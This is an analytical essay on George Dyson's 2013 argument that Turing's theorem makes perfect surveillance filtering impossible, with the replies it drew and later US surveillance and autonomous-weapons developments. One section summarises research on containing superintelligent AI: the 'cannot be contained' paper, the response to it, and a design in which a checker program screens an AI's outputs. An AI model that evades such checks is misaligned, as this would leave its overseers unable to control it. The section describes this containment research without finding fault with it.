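Turing's proof is still a reasonable analogy for filtering ideas. People who write rules in advance cannot foresee everything, and the stricter they make the rules, the more harmless things they forbid. Censors faced this trade-off long before Turing. His theorem shows that, for programs, it never disappears completely, even with exact definitions and unlimited computing power. The trade-off is probably worse for ideas, which are vaguer, but the hard cases in the theorem are programs that somebody constructs to be hard, and most ideas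 that interest the police may be much easier to judge.

The analogy between Turing's proof and filtering ideas is closest when someone is trying to defeat the filter. The author in the librarian story defeats the catalogue by reading it, and Melo and colleagues describe a program that contains a copy of its own verifier and does the opposite of whatever the verifier predicts. In a passage about secrecy, Dyson writes that the bad actors to worry about most are "the ones who suspect that they are being watched". He doesn't connect this with Turing, but it is the closest his essay comes to a real-life version of the proof.

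Dyson calls the impossibility of perfect filtering "the fatal flaw in the ideal of a security state". An impossibility proof would be the right reply to an official who promised perfection, but most security agencies accept that they make mistakes, and an agency could accept everything Turing proved without changing what it does. To show that an agency does more harm than good, a critic has to estimate how many harmless people or ideas it flags for each dangerous one, which is the argument from base rates. Better tests would weaken that argument but not Turing's proof, though the proof is compatible with an error rate too small for anyone to notice.

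### Jogalekar's endorsement

The chemist and blogger Ashutosh Jogalekar endorsed the argument in *NSA and the problem of distinguishing good ideas from bad ones*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network. He liked that Dyson objected on technical grounds as well as legal and moral ones, and appealed to a limit that no supercomputer could overcome. Jogalekar wrote that an agency is "as likely to snare creative, good ideas in [its] net as bad ones".

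Turing's result doesn't involve probabilities, so this claim cannot follow from it. It is also unclear what Jogalekar means. He may mean that the filter is as likely to catch any given good idea as any given bad one. That filter would be no better than a coin toss, and the theorem doesn't rule out a much better one. Or he may mean that about half of what the filter catches is good, which is too optimistic when bad ideas are rare. The imagined test for plotters was far better than a coin toss, yet nearly everyone it flagged was innocent.

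Jogalekar makes a better point later in the post, without relying on Turing. An agency that works from snippets, links and metadata is judging ideas it has not seen in full, whereas a censor can read a book before judging it. He also concedes that nobody wants every potentially bad idea to play out in reality. That concession matters for Dyson because his only alternative to filtering, taken literally, is to try the ideas out.

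### The same dispute about AI systems

Alfonseca and colleagues used the filter argument to ask whether people could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, the 2021 journal version, received a good deal of press attention. It argues that "total containment is, in principle, impossible", since no procedure can determine for every program whether it will harm people. In the 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues had considered formal verification, which means proving properties of software, but set it aside as suitable only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. The 123 libraries suggest that the restrictions are now looser, although proving that a library cannot crash falls far short of proving that an AI system cannot do harm.

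Within weeks, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future AI systems. The disagreement depends on the same point as Dyson's firewall, that a result about all programs does not settle what one can prove about a program designed to make proof possible.

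Melo and colleagues develop this into a proposal. They accept that no procedure can check every possible AI system, and suggest that engineers build systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. In one design, a second program checks each output of the AI and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. This works if the AI always finishes its computation. An AI agent that runs in an open-ended loop may never finish, so they would also require every system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the checking program, because someone first has to define which outputs are acceptable.

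## Dyson's case for open surveillance and how readers replied

Despite his argument about filters, Dyson would let the NSA keep collecting data; he only wants it to stop hiding what it does. "What do we have to do, turn all the computers off?" he asks, and answers that "we just need to turn off the secrecy" and collect and mine the data in the open. He would leave the choice to ordinary citizens, who he thinks can tell regular police from secret police.

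### An open archive and an open court

In his most concrete proposal, which is one sentence long, Dyson thinks reasonable people might support "a global Internet memory buffer for law enforcement purposes" if an open court controlled access to it under open rules. In computing, a buffer holds data until newer data replace them. Dyson doesn't say how long this one would keep data, whether it would hold whole messages or only metadata, or which country's court would control access. The last omission is awkward in an essay for a German newspaper, since a court in Washington could follow open rules and still give Germans few rights.

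The buffer would presumably take in everyone's traffic, which would make it bigger than either programme that Snowden disclosed. Dyson does not oppose mass collection as such. His proposal resembles the telephone programme, which also had a large store of data, rules about who could search it, and a court. But the public did not know about the telephone programme before Snowden, and its court sat in secret.

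Dyson's model for open surveillance is Britain's security cameras, which he says are everywhere, in plain view, and used by the police under rules defined "in open court". The rules come mostly from Parliament and official codes of practice, but these are public too, so the error does little harm to his argument. Britain is a strange choice, though, because it was also running a secret internet surveillance programme, which Dyson doesn't mention. Five weeks before the essay appeared, *The Guardian* reported from Snowden's documents that the British agency GCHQ was tapping fibre-optic cables under a programme called Tempora. GCHQ kept the content for about three days and the metadata for up to thirty.

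People can also avoid a camera more easily than an archive of messages. Someone who sees a camera on a street corner can wait until they are home to have a private conversation, but the archive would still record it if they had it by email.

The historian Quentin Skinner raised a deeper objection in an interview that summer, though he was not discussing Dyson. The columnist John Naughton quoted the interview on his blog, alongside *Turing, the NSA and the decision problem*, his post about Dyson's essay. Skinner explains that, on the republican theory of freedom, people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if nobody uses that power. Surveillance therefore takes away liberty simply by existing. Dyson's openness would also let more people know about the surveillance, and Skinner says such knowledge makes matters much worse. People can't tell what might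 happen to them if they say certain things, so they may keep quiet.

Dyson could reply that Skinner objects to arbitrary power, and that a court with public rules makes power less arbitrary. People would know what the police may look for and could challenge a search. This is a reasonable answer if the court does restrain the police. It would not satisfy Skinner, who thinks this kind of freedom can be guaranteed only "where there is no surveillance".

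Turing's theorem doesn't support Dyson's proposal for open surveillance, because if no procedure can perfectly sort dangerous ideas from good ones, an open agency can't do it either. A better argument for openness, which Dyson doesn't make, is that a system bound to make mistakes needs outsiders who can find them, and people can't contest an error they never hear about. Dyson quotes the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, who reacted to the announcement of the Department of Homeland Security by saying that "what we need is a Department of Homeland Arithmetic". Dyson agrees but doesn't explain the joke. If Minsky meant that officials should work out the odds first, the remark has more to do with base rates than with Turing's theorem.

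An intelligence officer would object that publicity helps the people the agency is trying to catch. Dyson answers that the most worrying of them already suspect they are being watched. But careless plotters are dangerous too. Zazi emailed his question about explosives to an Al Qaeda courier, so either he didn't suspect surveillance or he took the risk. An open system could publish its rules while keeping its targets secret, as police often do with wiretap warrants. Dyson may have this in mind, though he doesn't distinguish between secret rules and secret targets.

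### Corona as a precedent

Dyson cites the path from the Corona satellites to Google Earth as historical evidence that a secret programme can come into the open "without necessarily being brought to a halt". Corona itself doesn't show this, because by his own account it ended about 1972, and it stayed secret until 1995, about 23 years later.

Dyson's concession that politicians would have cancelled Corona if it had been open also weakens his case. He thinks openness would have led to the wrong decision then, yet he wants to trust the public with a similar decision about the NSA. He could call Corona an exception, but an NSA official in 2013 could have made the same claim about PRISM.

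The best defence of the precedent is that Dyson means satellite photography in general, which began with Corona. The United States kept photographing other countries from orbit after 1972, even after the Corona pictures were released and free satellite images spread across the internet. The pictures remained useful although other governments knew that satellites passed overhead, so the example does show that a method of spying can remain useful after it becomes public. It is weaker evidence about opening up a programme still in use, because the government released the old pictures while keeping the abilities of its newest satellites secret.

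Google Earth also differs from the proposed buffer in that anyone can look at its satellite pictures. The buffer's rules would be public, but Dyson presumably doesn't want everyone to see its contents, which would include other people's email. The history of satellite photography therefore doesn't show whether the public can supervise an archive it isn't allowed to see.

### Weapons and Eisenhower's warning

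Dyson also wants governments to abandon "the weaponization of codes" and autonomous weapons, "unilaterally if need be". He calls them two approaches to the same result. He would replace them with an open and inexpensive system of civilian defence. He gives the example of poison gas, which is still easy to obtain, though nearly everyone agrees not to use it again as it was used in the First World War.

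The comparison with gas makes his proposal look easier than it is. Gas was an unreliable weapon that armies could do without, whereas code can disable a power station without endangering soldiers, and a government that gives it up alone can still be attacked by others that haven't. Dyson says such battles "can never be won" but gives no argument for this. His advice about defence is stronger because it doesn't depend on what other countries do. An agency that hides a software flaw to exploit it leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

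The essay ends with Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb and became the first scientific director of ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that coordinated Corona. Over lunch in California 14 years earlier, York had told Dyson that people remember only a quarter of President Eisenhower's farewell address of January 1961, the warning about the military-industrial complex. In York's reading, the other three quarters were that the country needs a military-industrial complex, that it needs a scientific-technological elite, and that it must beware of that elite.

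Eisenhower's text supports York on the first pair, since Eisenhower acknowledged an "imperative need" for a permanent arms industry before he warned about its influence. York interprets the second pair more loosely. Eisenhower said that people should respect scientific research and warned that policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite", but he didn't say that the country needed the elite.

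Dyson applies York's formula to his own subject: "we need big data, and big algorithms—but beware." This fits his wish to keep the data collection going, but it gives officials little guidance, since someone who approved of everything the NSA was doing in 2013 could have agreed with it. The open court is the only one of his surveillance proposals that would give anyone the power to act on the warning.

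### The replies

Nicholas Carr, replying at Edge on 31 July 2013, accepts Dyson's account of how machines infer thoughts and extends the case to companies. His example is America Online (AOL), an internet provider that in 2006 released a log of every search made by more than half a million members over three months. AOL hoped the log would help researchers improve search engines, and it replaced each member's name with a number. Reporters from *The New York Times* worked out one woman's name and address from her searches in only a few hours. When they showed her the log, she said, "it's my whole personal life."

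The AOL case supports Dyson's claim that searches reveal a great deal about a person. But the reporters only had to identify one member, not predict what she would think next, and their success doesn't show how many others they could have identified. Carr concludes that "we are our metadata", although search terms are words that people type, which makes them closer to content. The case also shows that openness can do harm, since AOL meant well when it published the data, but Carr doesn't draw that lesson.

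Carr mainly argues that spy agencies depend on systems that internet companies built to monitor people for business. He wants to know what personal data the companies collect, how they use it and with whom they share it. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who wants stricter limits on surveillance, raised a similar concern in April 2026. He complained that the FBI, the Pentagon and immigration agencies could buy sensitive information from data brokers, although they would need a warrant to compel companies to hand it over (Congressional Record, 2026). A court that controlled only the government's own archive would have no authority over these purchases.

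Carr presents his reply as an addition to Dyson's essay, but his last sentence conflicts with the idea of a buffer. He writes that a stifling surveillance culture begins when someone first records data. If so, the harm starts before any court decides who may look at the data.

Dyson published his postscript two days later and did not answer Carr. In his second point, he suggests that PRISM might show, as Corona did, that the threat is smaller than people fear. If the government captured all the world's emails and broke all the encryption, it might find "mostly cat videos" and ordinary crime. He asks whether "the security-industrial complex" would tell the public.

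The question is a good one, but emails are harder to interpret than pictures of missiles. Corona's analysts could count launchers, and photographs of an empty field were good evidence that it held none. A lack of suspicious emails is weaker evidence that there is no plot, because plotters can avoid email. A filter for a whole population may also make the threat look larger than it is, because it flags so many innocent people.

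In January 2014, the Board partly answered Dyson's question by reporting that the telephone programme had contributed little. This account was more sceptical than the agencies' own, and producing it required both a leak and an independent body with access to secret files. The Board assessed the value of the programmes but did not count terrorists.

Dyson's third point, a single sentence, compares the "current security hysteria" to an autoimmune disease. The comparison fits his argument about filters, since an immune system that attacks healthy tissue is in effect producing false positives. It also fits his refusal to shut surveillance down, because people can't live without an immune system.

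Outside Edge, few people responded. Naughton called the essay an "interesting post" and quoted its closing paragraphs without adding an argument. Woodie (2013), in *Big Data, the Thought Police, and the Decision Problem*, summarised it for the trade publication Datanami and compared the surveillance to George Orwell's Thought Police. He noted that Dyson "doesn't dispute the need to conduct surveillance", but he confused Hilbert's question with Turing's answer. He also reported Dyson as saying that nobody can tell dangerous ideas from good ones, when Dyson had said only that nobody can do so perfectly.

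Woodie ended with President Obama's promise on 9 August of greater transparency. Obama said he was comfortable that if Americans examined the programmes and their safeguards, they would conclude that "these folks are following the law". This would not reassure Dyson, who had already explained that he found it disturbing if officials had broken laws to run PRISM, and more disturbing if they could run it without breaking any.

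Jogalekar endorsed Dyson's argument from Turing in a post on Scientific American's blog network. The essay seems to have drawn no published reply in Germany, where it first appeared, and no sustained scholarly discussion. By comparison, Edge lists five respondents to Schirrmacher's *Code Is Law*. In the four known replies to Dyson, no one openly disagreed with him, or questioned his step from programs to ideas or his use of Corona as a precedent.

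### What governments did later

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request records within two hops of a particular number if the surveillance court approved. The act also provided for outside experts to advise the court in important cases, and it required the government to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as practicable. These court provisions were a step towards the open court Dyson wanted. But Dyson had been willing to accept a large archive in return for openness, whereas Congress took this archive away from the NSA after the public learned about it.

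PRISM fared better. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024, and the collection has now continued for 13 years since it became public. This is the precedent Dyson needed in 2013, a secret programme that survived exposure. It is less clear that exposure has worked "to the benefit of all", as he hoped, because much of what the public would need to know is still secret.

Section 702 has since lapsed, but Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. The government has not published the opinion in which the court approved another year of surveillance. According to a WIRED account relayed in VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), the court gave its approval despite objecting to search filters that let analysts retrieve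 Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires.

The Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the executive branch to release the opinion by 15 May. It ignored them, according to Senator Wyden's office in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. The government then missed a legal deadline in September, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued for the opinion.

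Congress might renew the law before the public can read the opinion. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act early because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

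The dispute exposes a gap in Dyson's proposal. He asks for open rules, but many of the rules for searching this data are already public. If WIRED's account is right, analysts had a way around them, and the public needs the court's opinion to learn how. An open court would have to publish its findings about what officials actually do, and someone other than those officials would need the power to enforce publication.

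A dispute in December 2026 is closer to Dyson's worry about judging ideas in advance, though nobody involved seems to have drawn the comparison. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to pause mathematical work that could help break encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), but they restricted access to their findings and withheld their methods.

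Dyson's proposal on autonomous weapons has made slow progress. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries had wanted to start negotiating a rulebook, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The talks take place under a convention ratified by 128 countries, any of which can veto an agreement. The unilateral action Dyson suggested would avoid that veto, but the countries that would have to give up the most, including Russia and the United States, want fewer limits on developing the weapons.
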